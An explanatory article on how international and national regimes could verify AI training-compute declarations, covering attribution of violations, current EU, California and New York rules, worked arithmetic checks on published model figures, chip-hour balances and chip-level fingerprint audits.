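# Verifying AI training-compute declarations when the verification body cannot attribute violations

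## Declarations, checks and attribution: the basic ideas

Verifying training-compute declarations means having outsiders check what companies or states report about the computing power used in their largest AI training runs. No treaty requires such reports yet. Researchers and a scientific panel that advises the United Nations have proposed them, partly so that rival governments could follow each other's most capable systems without first agreeing on a halt. The proposals borrow from nuclear, chemical and test-ban inspection. As in those fields, an inspection body may have the authority to establish what happened but not to say who is to blame. It is an open question whether such a body could still deter false or missing reports.

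### Training compute and its visibility

Training an AI model means running a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Each adjustment takes a vast number of multiplications and additions. *Training compute* is the total number of these operations over the whole run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers that can have a fractional part. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a developer must declare a run or accept limits on it.

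Ordinary equipment cannot perform the amounts of computation that interest governments. A single AI chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, would need more than 3,000 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers therefore connect thousands of chips and run them for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND and others, defines "large-scale" AI as using thousands of high-end chips over multiple months.

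An installation of that size is hard to disguise. It uses a great deal of electricity and needs cooling, fast networking and chips from a very narrow supply chain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of production of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. Computing power can also be counted, while data and algorithms can't be in any useful sense, and chips can't be copied like files. Baker and colleagues considered tracking other inputs and found them less suitable, because electricity has too many other uses and stored data or code takes up too little space.

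Finding a data centre is much easier than finding out what its chips have computed. Mark Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and strategy, points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. He places AI clusters uneasily between missile silos, which are large, fixed and have few other uses, and fermenters, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. To judge whether a run stayed below a threshold, an inspector might ask for chip inventories, utilisation records, network traffic and details of the training program. These records would also show how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks lie.

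This visibility will also decline, because developers need less hardware to reach a given capability as manufacturers produce more and faster chips and training methods become more efficient. Baker and colleagues conclude that no one can enforce a fixed limit indefinitely, and that verification is better suited to monitoring the newest and largest systems while others prepare defences.

### What a declaration contains, and two questions to ask of it

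A *declaration* is a party's own report of the AI chips it holds, or of the training runs it has done or plans. The company or state that makes it is the *declaring party*, and the organisation that checks it is the *verification body*. Baker and colleagues would require an ownership declaration, which lists large clusters, and a declaration of use, which covers model weights, training data, code and supporting material such as intermediate results and hardware utilisation. Because the material in a declaration of use includes a developer's most valuable secrets, under their proposal developers would submit it through secured hardware that runs agreed tests and releases little more than the result.

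The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a lighter arrangement. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computing power would verify the notification before granting access to a large cluster. The developer's figures could then be checked against the records of the rental company, which has different interests. This independent check is not available when the developer owns its data centres.

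The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, is the established model for checking declarations. Its inspectors assess *correctness*, whether what a state declared is true, and *completeness*, whether the state declared everything it should have. A declaration can be correct but incomplete if, for example, every container in the declared store holds what its label says but the state also has a second, undeclared store.

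Baker and colleagues reworked an IAEA framework so that its parts fit together logically. If the four claims below all hold, no one has used large-scale AI compute for a forbidden purpose. The last column is inferred from their scheme and describes what a verification body would know when it first noticed something wrong.

| Subgoal | Claim to check | Violation it would expose | Name known at the start |
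|---|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The declared run took place as described | A false declaration | The declaring party |
| 1.B | The declared run complies with the rules | An honest declaration of a forbidden run | The declaring party |
| 2.A | Declared clusters did no other large-scale work | A hidden run on known chips | The cluster's owner, perhaps not its user |
| 2.B | No large clusters exist outside the declarations | A run on hidden chips | Possibly none |

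Subgoal 1.A covers correctness, and 2.A and 2.B together cover completeness. Subgoal 1.B covers neither, since a developer can truthfully report a run that the rules prohibit.

A violator needs to evade only one of these checks and will normally pick the weakest. Baker and colleagues therefore approximate a regime's chance of catching a violation by its chance at the weakest subgoal. If inspectors would catch nine violations in ten at three of the subgoals and three in ten at the fourth, the regime's chance is about 30%, well below the average of 75%. They acknowledge exceptions, since a violator may accept a higher risk of detection to avoid the expense of building a secret data centre, or may spread several small violations across the subgoals.

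### The reference case

Daley's August 2026 article in War on the Rocks gives a concrete example of an agreement between the United States and China. Neither country could carry out an AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on covered chips without declaring it in advance and submitting it to monitoring. National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive narrowly specified records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested non-compliance, the secretariat would request managed access, an inspection on negotiated terms that protect unrelated secrets. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

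The agreement gives each side warning of what the other is doing but sets no caps, so it requires less of the parties than a limit on capability would. It still depends on both governments preferring fewer surprises to the advantage of concealment, an assumption Daley states openly. A government that expected a lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly would have little reason to join, however good the monitoring. The two-party form is also a simplification, because other states host relevant chips and cloud services, and a working regime would need their cooperation.

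Verifying compute declarations would also require a decision about how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and Washington was asking for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Daley reads both numbers as political rather than technical judgements about how much uncertainty was tolerable. The choice for AI compute is also political. Baker and colleagues expect that a verifier will never be certain and may have to accept about 90% confidence as sufficient.

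### Three things called attribution

Suppose that under this agreement an American developer declares a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but power records from the data centre indicate 3 × 10²⁶. The mismatch is a *discrepancy*, and at this stage its cause is unknown. *Fact-finding* would establish how many operations the chips performed. Three questions would remain, and people use "attribution" loosely for all of them.

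*Attribution of cause* means deciding whether the discrepancy came from error, malfunction or deliberate misreporting. The developer may have left out an early phase of training because it read the counting rule differently, a power meter may have drifted, or someone may have lied. *Attribution of actor* means deciding who was responsible: the developer, the cloud provider that rented out the chips, an employee, or a government standing behind any of them. A *finding of non-compliance* is a formal decision that a party has broken its obligations.

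Determining the cause of a discrepancy, identifying who was responsible and making a finding of non-compliance are separate steps, and any of them can happen without the others. A deliberately wiped log is good evidence of intent but may not show whose intent it was. If the agreement obliges parties to declare accurately, with no exception for honest mistakes, a body could make a finding of non-compliance against a developer that merely miscounted. Governments may also decline to make a finding when the cause and the actor are both clear, because it would commit them to a response they would rather avoid. Baker and colleagues likewise list two separate challenges: what to do about unclear signs of a violation, and how to tell whether a provider or its customer is at fault and whether a government backed a company's breach.

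Existing inspection bodies divide this work in different ways. The IAEA verifies compliance and refers apparent non-compliance to states for enforcement, mainly by reporting it to the UN Security Council. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sent a fact-finding mission to Syria in 2014 to determine whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons, but its mandate did not include identifying who had used them. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, the monitoring organisation supplies data and member states judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

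For AI compute, the difference between a false declaration and a missing one matters more than any of these divisions of labour. When a declaration is false, the secretariat knows from the start which company filed it and which site it concerns, so the main open question is whether the company made an error or intended to deceive. A developer may have passed on a provider's false figure in good faith, or filed one on a ministry's orders, but investigators still have someone to question who has a duty to answer. If that party refuses, Baker and colleagues note, the rules can treat the refusal as a violation in its own right and as grounds for presuming a more serious one, as happens in nuclear inspection.

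Investigators of an undeclared run may start without a suspect. The first sign might be an unexplained power load, a batch of chips missing from an inventory, or a tip from an intelligence service. If the run took place in a declared data centre, the secretariat can begin with the owner, who may or may not have known what a customer was doing. If it took place in a hidden one, the location may implicate a state without revealing the operator or the government's role. Daley distinguishes the clandestine cluster, which is a problem of detection, from a run distributed across several firms or countries, which is a problem of accounting and attribution. In the second case, each host may see only an unremarkable share of the work, and no single government sees the whole run.

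Intent is often easier to infer from undeclared compute than from a false declaration, because few organisations assemble thousands of chips in secret by accident. Innocent cases, such as a developer who believed that a run fell under the threshold, are more likely to turn up in known data centres than in secret ones. A false declaration therefore comes from a known actor whose motive is uncertain, whereas undeclared compute suggests a fairly clear motive but leaves the actor uncertain. A verification body that may not assign blame loses something different in each case. Since violators choose the weakest check, a regime that is good at testing declarations but poor at finding undeclared compute would encourage them not to declare, which is also the kind of violation where it is hardest to identify who is responsible.

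### Where things stand in December 2026

No international body verifies AI compute, and the reference case is still hypothetical. So far, governments have produced only voluntary commitments and talks, most of them less than three months old.

In the United States, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, an internal team that tests those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The four layers do not include reporting training compute. There is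 also no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of its "self-policing aspect". *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written for Homeland Security News Wire by a former negotiator of national-security agreements with companies, objects that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, which gives an auditor no promise to test. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, the White House announced after a meeting on 3 December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). These dates make it possible to see whether a company has done what it undertook, but they do not create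 a body that could check one company's figures against another's.

The United States and China now have a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other. China's account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), matches the American one on the dialogue and the channel and is no more specific. The governments later confirmed 27 November for the next session, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN).

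The channel could eventually carry the kind of notice that the reference case requires, but the two countries would have to take other steps first. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would need a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A compute agreement would need the same two steps and a way to check the reports.

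Britain has proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree during the British presidency in 2027. One of its four guardrails, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. This would establish a principle of outside verification, but there is not yet a rule about compute or a body to apply one. Few people know what form the compact will take, and the government will probably avoid any substantial move at the G20 summit in Miami this month, according to a Politico analysis summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek news report.

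Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how to turn governance goals into concrete claims that someone can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing. Experts disagree widely about readiness. For verification built into chips, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Baker and colleagues think that states could set up whistleblower programmes and staff interviews with relatively little preparation, but that an evader could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based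 methods until substantial further research is done.

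## Writing a declaration and checking its arithmetic

### What a party would report

A declaration is easiest to check when it contains several figures that must agree with one another. A compute threshold uses total FLOP, which no meter in a data centre displays. Developers calculate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. If a party also reports those underlying figures, an inspector can repeat the calculation without visiting the site.

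A declaration needs separate entries for chips held and chips used. If a developer holds 100,000 chips and trains a model on 16,000 of them, a truthful report of the run would not account for the other 84,000, and a truthful inventory would not show what any of the chips computed. Nuclear inspectors start with the inventory. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the itemised listing that a nuclear facility must file, which gives the type, quantity, location and physical form of its material and any changes since the last report. Krawec's equivalent for AI is a "hardware inventory report" on everything in use at a data centre, from chips and memory to networking and cooling. Developers or data-centre operators would send it confidentially to a central authority. Krawec rates the idea as hard to achieve soon because no authority has the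 power to demand such reports.

A report on a training run would give the total FLOP and the chip-hours, which are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they worked. The chip model and chip-hours together set a ceiling on the FLOP. The report would give the dates and site, which tie the run to a particular inventory and electricity bill. The party would also have to state the run's purpose, because usually only training counts toward a threshold.

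Under the agreement Daley outlines, the party declares its compute before training starts, so its first figure is a forecast. That forecast can turn out wrong without being a false declaration, because runs get extended, cut short or restarted. A workable regime would therefore need a second filing after the run, with the first kept for comparison.

### What counts toward the total

Developers used to build a model mostly in one long *pre-training* run on a large body of text. They now add other stages. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Developers also train on *synthetic data*, which is text written by another model, and use *distillation*, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger parent model. Each stage uses compute, so a counting rule has to include or exclude it.

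The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the EU's AI Act, contain the most detailed rule now in use. Developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. A developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100. A developer that builds on existing weights also counts the compute used to train them.

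Developers need not count several large items: evaluations, research that only taught their staff something, training auxiliary models that score outputs, and training a parent model used in distillation. They also need not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public text. A developer could therefore lower its declared total by publishing the data it generated.

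California's rule is shorter. The threshold counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). That wording does not mention synthetic data. The table applies four rules to one invented project, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Work done | Final pre-training only | California's wording | EU guidelines | Everything |
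|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training that produced the model | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Earlier pre-training run, abandoned | – | – | – | 1.5 |
| Private synthetic data | – | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning after release | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Training the parent model | – | – | – | 6.0 |
| Scoring models and evaluations | – | – | – | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **7.0** | **9.5** | **10.5** | **18.5** |

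With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer would have to declare this project under the EU's rule but not California's. Some entries are also debatable. The Commission's list of exemptions covers exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data but does not mention abandoned pre-training runs. If the developer had started the final run from the abandoned run's saved weights, the 1.5 would have to be included. A California regulator could argue that making the training data is part of the original run.

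Now suppose that the developer declares 7.0 and inspectors find evidence of 18.5. The developer can accept every measurement and reply that it read the rule differently. The dispute is then about what "training" means, which a body that may only establish facts cannot settle. An itemised declaration would prevent much of this. If the form has separate lines for the abandoned run and the parent model, whether or not they count toward the threshold, then entering zero for either one is false if chips spent weeks on it, however the developer defines training. The developer could still claim a clerical error.

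### What the law requires now

Three laws now use a compute threshold, and a United States federal scheme used one until January 2025. They differ in whether anyone outside the company sees a compute figure.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Compute figure required | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP on the EU market | European Commission | Yes, with the method | The Commission's AI Office |
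| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million revenue | The public; incidents go to the state emergency office | No | State Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No | The same office |
| US executive order, 2023–25 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and owners of very large clusters | Department of Commerce | Yes, for clusters | The department, by written questions |

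The EU's rule comes closest to a compute declaration. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that one will. Because companies allocate chips long in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. The provider reports the estimate to two significant figures and describes how it reached it. It may use any method if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

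When one company modifies another's model, it takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure, it can use fixed values of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for the most capable class of models and a third of 10²³ for the rest, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Act also excludes military and national-security systems, and models that developers use only for research before any release. Those exclusions would remove many of the runs that rival governments most want to know about.

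The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The documents that providers must keep for it cover both computing resources and energy consumption, so it can check one figure against the other. A July 2026 amendment to the Act delayed other duties but not those for general-purpose models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

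The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The Mondaq article lists their subjects as safety, security, outside evaluations, monitoring after release and summaries of training data, but not the accuracy of compute estimates. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office has mostly relied on technical talks with companies and expects to use formal powers when talks are not enough.

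In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, uses a compute threshold to decide which developers it covers. It makes those developers publish safety information about their models, but the required reports do not include a FLOP total. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Management, and the Attorney General enforces the law, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature (2025). The law also protects whistleblowers, who may be the most likely source of evidence that a company has wrongly treated itself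 as below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers will have to file a disclosure statement, which mainly identifies the company, before they develop, deploy or operate a covered model in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that developers must renew the statement every two years and that legislators removed an earlier requirement for outside audits. None of the section headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* concerns audits, which is consistent with that account.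 However, the new office can make rules, so it could try to ask for compute figures later.

The American federal scheme was the only one of the four that covered chips held as well as models trained. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second (about 100,000 H100s) to report its location and total computing power. The Department of Commerce proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and the department never finalized the proposal.

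A recent proposal would limit models by their performance instead of their training compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, from November 2026, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on capability limits that change over time. They suggest using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions of the next word or word-fragment are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. An inspector could measure this on a finished model without reconstructing its training history, so the disputes over synthetic data and abandoned runs would disappear.

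Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives Anthropic's own figures and offers to collaborate. Kaplan argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. For the last reason, a compute count also has to include reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit would apply only to models that someone presents for testing, so inspectors would still need chip records to find out whether there were others.

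### Checking the sum for one run

A *desk check* tests whether the figures in a declaration agree, using arithmetic alone. The Commission's guidelines give two formulas that suit it. The architecture formula estimates the work from the model's design. For a standard "dense" language model, in which every parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word), the formula is:

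FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from how training works. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. The hardware formula starts from the machines:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

*Utilisation* is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieved. It is always well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because hardware fails.

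Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024, for a reader to write a declaration and check its arithmetic. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. Six times their product is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the total Meta reported.

The published model card gives 30.84 million H100-hours, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations a second, which is also the Commission's figure, the chips could have performed at most 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The reported total is about 35% of this maximum. That utilisation is plausible because Meta's paper reports 38% to 43% while the system was running, and the run was productive for a little over 90% of the time, which together give roughly 34% to 39%.

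The check depends heavily on the utilisation that the inspector expects. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. An inspector who applied that figure to Meta's chip-hours would get 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and suspect Meta of leaving out almost a third of its compute. Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's best achievable utilisation as an unsolved research problem.

The uncertainty would also benefit a dishonest developer. Suppose inspectors know the chip-hours exactly and accept any utilisation between 30% and 45%. The same 30.84 million hours could then represent anything from 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that achieved 45% and reported 30% would hide 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the EU's entire notification threshold. The Commission's 30% allowance leaves similar room for understatement. A provider could report a run of exactly 10²⁶ FLOP as 7.7 × 10²⁵ and stay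 within the margin, although a provider that knew the true figure could not honestly call the lower one its best judgement. An agreement with a threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore need to require declarations from well below it, perhaps from 7 × 10²⁵, so that a developer could not avoid all scrutiny of a run by underestimating its compute.

Number formats and model design can cause much larger errors. Chips perform more operations a second on shorter, less precise numbers, and an H100's peak roughly doubles when it moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. The Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision. A declaration therefore has to state the number format, or the ceiling is ambiguous by a factor of two. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, a design called *mixture of experts*, and for these the architecture formula needs the number of active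 parameters, not the total.

A more basic limitation of a desk check is that the declaring party supplies both of the figures being compared. A developer that leaves out a fifth of its training tokens and a fifth of its chip-hours will still show normal utilisation and pass. The check is stronger when one of the figures comes from another source, such as a cloud company's invoice or a chip inventory that inspectors have already counted. Sensors and re-running parts of the training can also supply independent evidence, but they require access to the site or to the developer's data.

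### When outsiders do the sum

The argument over DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows that people can still doubt a consistent declaration. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, from December 2024, puts training at 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million. According to the report, this total excludes earlier research and experiments.

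The figures for DeepSeek-V3 agree with each other. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The architecture formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chip-hours allow at most 9.9 × 10²⁴ in 16-bit arithmetic, so the implied utilisation is 33%, close to Meta's. An analyst who used all 671 billion parameters would get a total eighteen times too high and would wrongly accuse the company of omitting most of its compute.

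Many commentators took $5.6 million as the cost of developing DeepSeek's model, and others then attacked the figure as impossibly low. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation and had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. Both accounts can be true, because DeepSeek reported a single run on 2,048 chips that would have lasted about 57 days, while SemiAnalysis was estimating everything the company held. The public had no figures connecting the two. The calculation therefore supports DeepSeek's account of the final run but can't rule out large unreported runs on other chips.

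Outside estimates are much weaker when a developer publishes nothing. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its 90% interval runs from about 8 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, a more than fivefold range. That interval includes the EU's notification threshold of 10²⁵, so on public evidence alone Epoch could not be confident that GPT-4, one of the most closely studied models in the world, had passed it. An estimate this uncertain might justify a question to a developer, but it could not show that a declaration was false unless the declared figure was off by a factor of several.

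### Balancing the chip-hours

Nuclear inspectors deal with the stock and its use together by drawing up a *material balance*. In the process Krawec describes, a facility's inventory listing feeds into a calculation that compares the state's declarations with what inspectors have measured, in order to detect loss or diversion. For one facility over one period:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

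If every measurement were perfect, an honest plant's discrepancy would always be zero. Real measurements have errors, so inspectors ask whether the discrepancy is too large for error to explain. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the accuracy the IAEA expects of plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. The standard error (the typical size of the discrepancy at an honest plant) is 80 kg.

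If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of honest years and want a 95% chance of detecting a real loss, the loss must be at least about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one nuclear device. The balance alone therefore cannot provide enough assurance at large plants, so the IAEA adds cameras, seals and continuous monitoring.

For chips the stock half of this balance is easier. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so opening stock plus purchases, minus sales and scrapped units, should equal the closing count almost exactly. Chip-hours are harder, because nobody can store them. A chip-hour that no one uses disappears, and there is no closing stock to weigh. Idle time takes its place in the equation:

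unaccounted chip-hours = available chip-hours − declared use − idle and repair time

A hypothetical data centre begins a 90-day quarter with 80,000 H100s and installs 20,000 more halfway through. The first group provides 172.8 million chip-hours and the second 21.6 million. A site with mixed chips would first convert them all to H100-equivalents. The standard errors below are illustrative assumptions.

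| Entry | Million chip-hours | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 194.4 | 1.9 |
| Declared training | 70.0 | 1.4 |
| Serving users | 60.0 | 3.0 |
| Research and other work | 35.0 | 1.8 |
| Idle and repair | 25.0 | 2.5 |
| **Unaccounted** | **4.4** | **4.9** |

If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 4.9 million. The gap of 4.4 million is smaller than one standard error, so it is not evidence of hidden use. With the same tolerances as in the nuclear example, inspectors could reliably detect a hidden use of about 16 million chip-hours. At Meta's 35% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, so 16 million hours represent 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. A run using a quarter of Llama's compute would need only about 7.7 million hours, and inspectors would miss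 it about half the time. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 80 million hours, two-fifths of everything available, and inspectors would easily detect it.

An operator could also hide a training run without leaving a gap, by overstating idle time or listing the run as work for users. The entries would still add up, because the balance checks only that every hour has an entry, not that the entry is right. Inspectors therefore need separate evidence of which chips were idle and which were training, and their check will be only as accurate as the weakest of that evidence.

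Spreading the work across sites is another way to stay within the margin. Twenty data centres like this one could each contribute 4 million hours to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the gap at each would be smaller than one standard error. An inspector who added the twenty balances together would find 80 million hours missing against a combined standard error of about 22 million, and would have good reason to investigate. This test works only if the errors are independent. If all twenty operators measured idle time with the same faulty method, their errors would be in the same direction and could total 98 million hours, enough to conceal the run. The inspector would also need the balances from every site, including those with different owners or in different countries.

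## Auditing a declared training run

A desk check and a chip-hour balance both rely on figures that the declaring party supplies. An audit adds evidence that the party cannot easily alter, taken from the chips, the cables leaving the data centre or the people who work there. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the first detailed design for such an audit.

### Fingerprints on the chip

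The weights of a large model do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them across several chips. Each training update changes the weights on every chip. A copy of one chip's weights, taken at a random moment, is therefore a trace of a particular run at a particular stage. Shavit's scheme uses these traces in five steps.

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software (its firmware) briefly pauses the chip and copies the piece of the model in its memory to the developer's own storage.
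2. The firmware computes a *hash* of the copy. A hash is a short digital fingerprint: the same data always gives the same hash, any change to the data gives a different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The firmware stores the hash where the chip's owner cannot alter it.
3. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order and intermediate versions of the model.
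4. The verifier picks chips at random from a register of owners. Inspectors confirm each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. For every hash, the developer must produce the transcript of a run that would have put those exact weights on that chip. The verifier then tests whether the transcript is genuine.

The verifier sees only hashes until the last step, and even then the developer does not have to hand over the data. Developers would have to keep transcripts of small runs as well as large ones, because a fragment of weights does not show how big its run was. If no transcript matches a hash, the chip did work that the developer has not explained, and an investigation would have to find out why.

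### How many chips to inspect

To catch a run, the verifier needs to find only one chip that took part in it and logged a hash at the time. Shavit calculates the sample from the chance of missing every such chip. The chance that a randomly chosen chip would give the run away is:

q = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

The first part is the share of the owner's chips that the run occupied. The second is the chance that one of those chips logged at least one hash during the inspection window. If inspectors examine s chips, they miss the run with probability (1 − q)^s. To keep that probability down to 1 − p, they need:

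s = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q) × (Tₘ ÷ T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each window | To be calculated |
| p | Chance of detection that the verifier wants | 0.9 |
| H | Size of run to detect, in FLOP | 10²⁶ |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (an H100 at 10¹⁵ a second) |
| T | Length of the run, in days | 30 |
| Tₘ | Length of the inspection window, in days | 30 |
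| C | Chips that the party owns | 1,000,000 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 1.16 million chip-days, or about 38,600 H100s for 30 days, which is 3.86% of the fleet. At 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip logs three a month on average, and about 5% of chips log none. The share of the fleet that worked on the run and logged at least one snapshot, q, is therefore 3.67%. For a 90% chance of sampling at least one of these chips, inspectors need to examine 2.303 ÷ 0.03735 = 61.7, or 62 chips a month out of a million.

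| Chips owned | Share used by the run | Chips to inspect each month |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 38.6% | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.86% | 62 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.386% | 627 |

The sample grows in proportion to the fleet because the same run occupies a smaller share of a larger fleet. Faster chips also increase the sample because the run fits on fewer of them. In the one-million case, a sample of only 124 chips would give 99% detection. Spreading the run over 90 days would not help a violator much. The run would need only a third as many chips, but inspectors would have three chances to find one, and the required monthly sample would rise only from 62 to 63.

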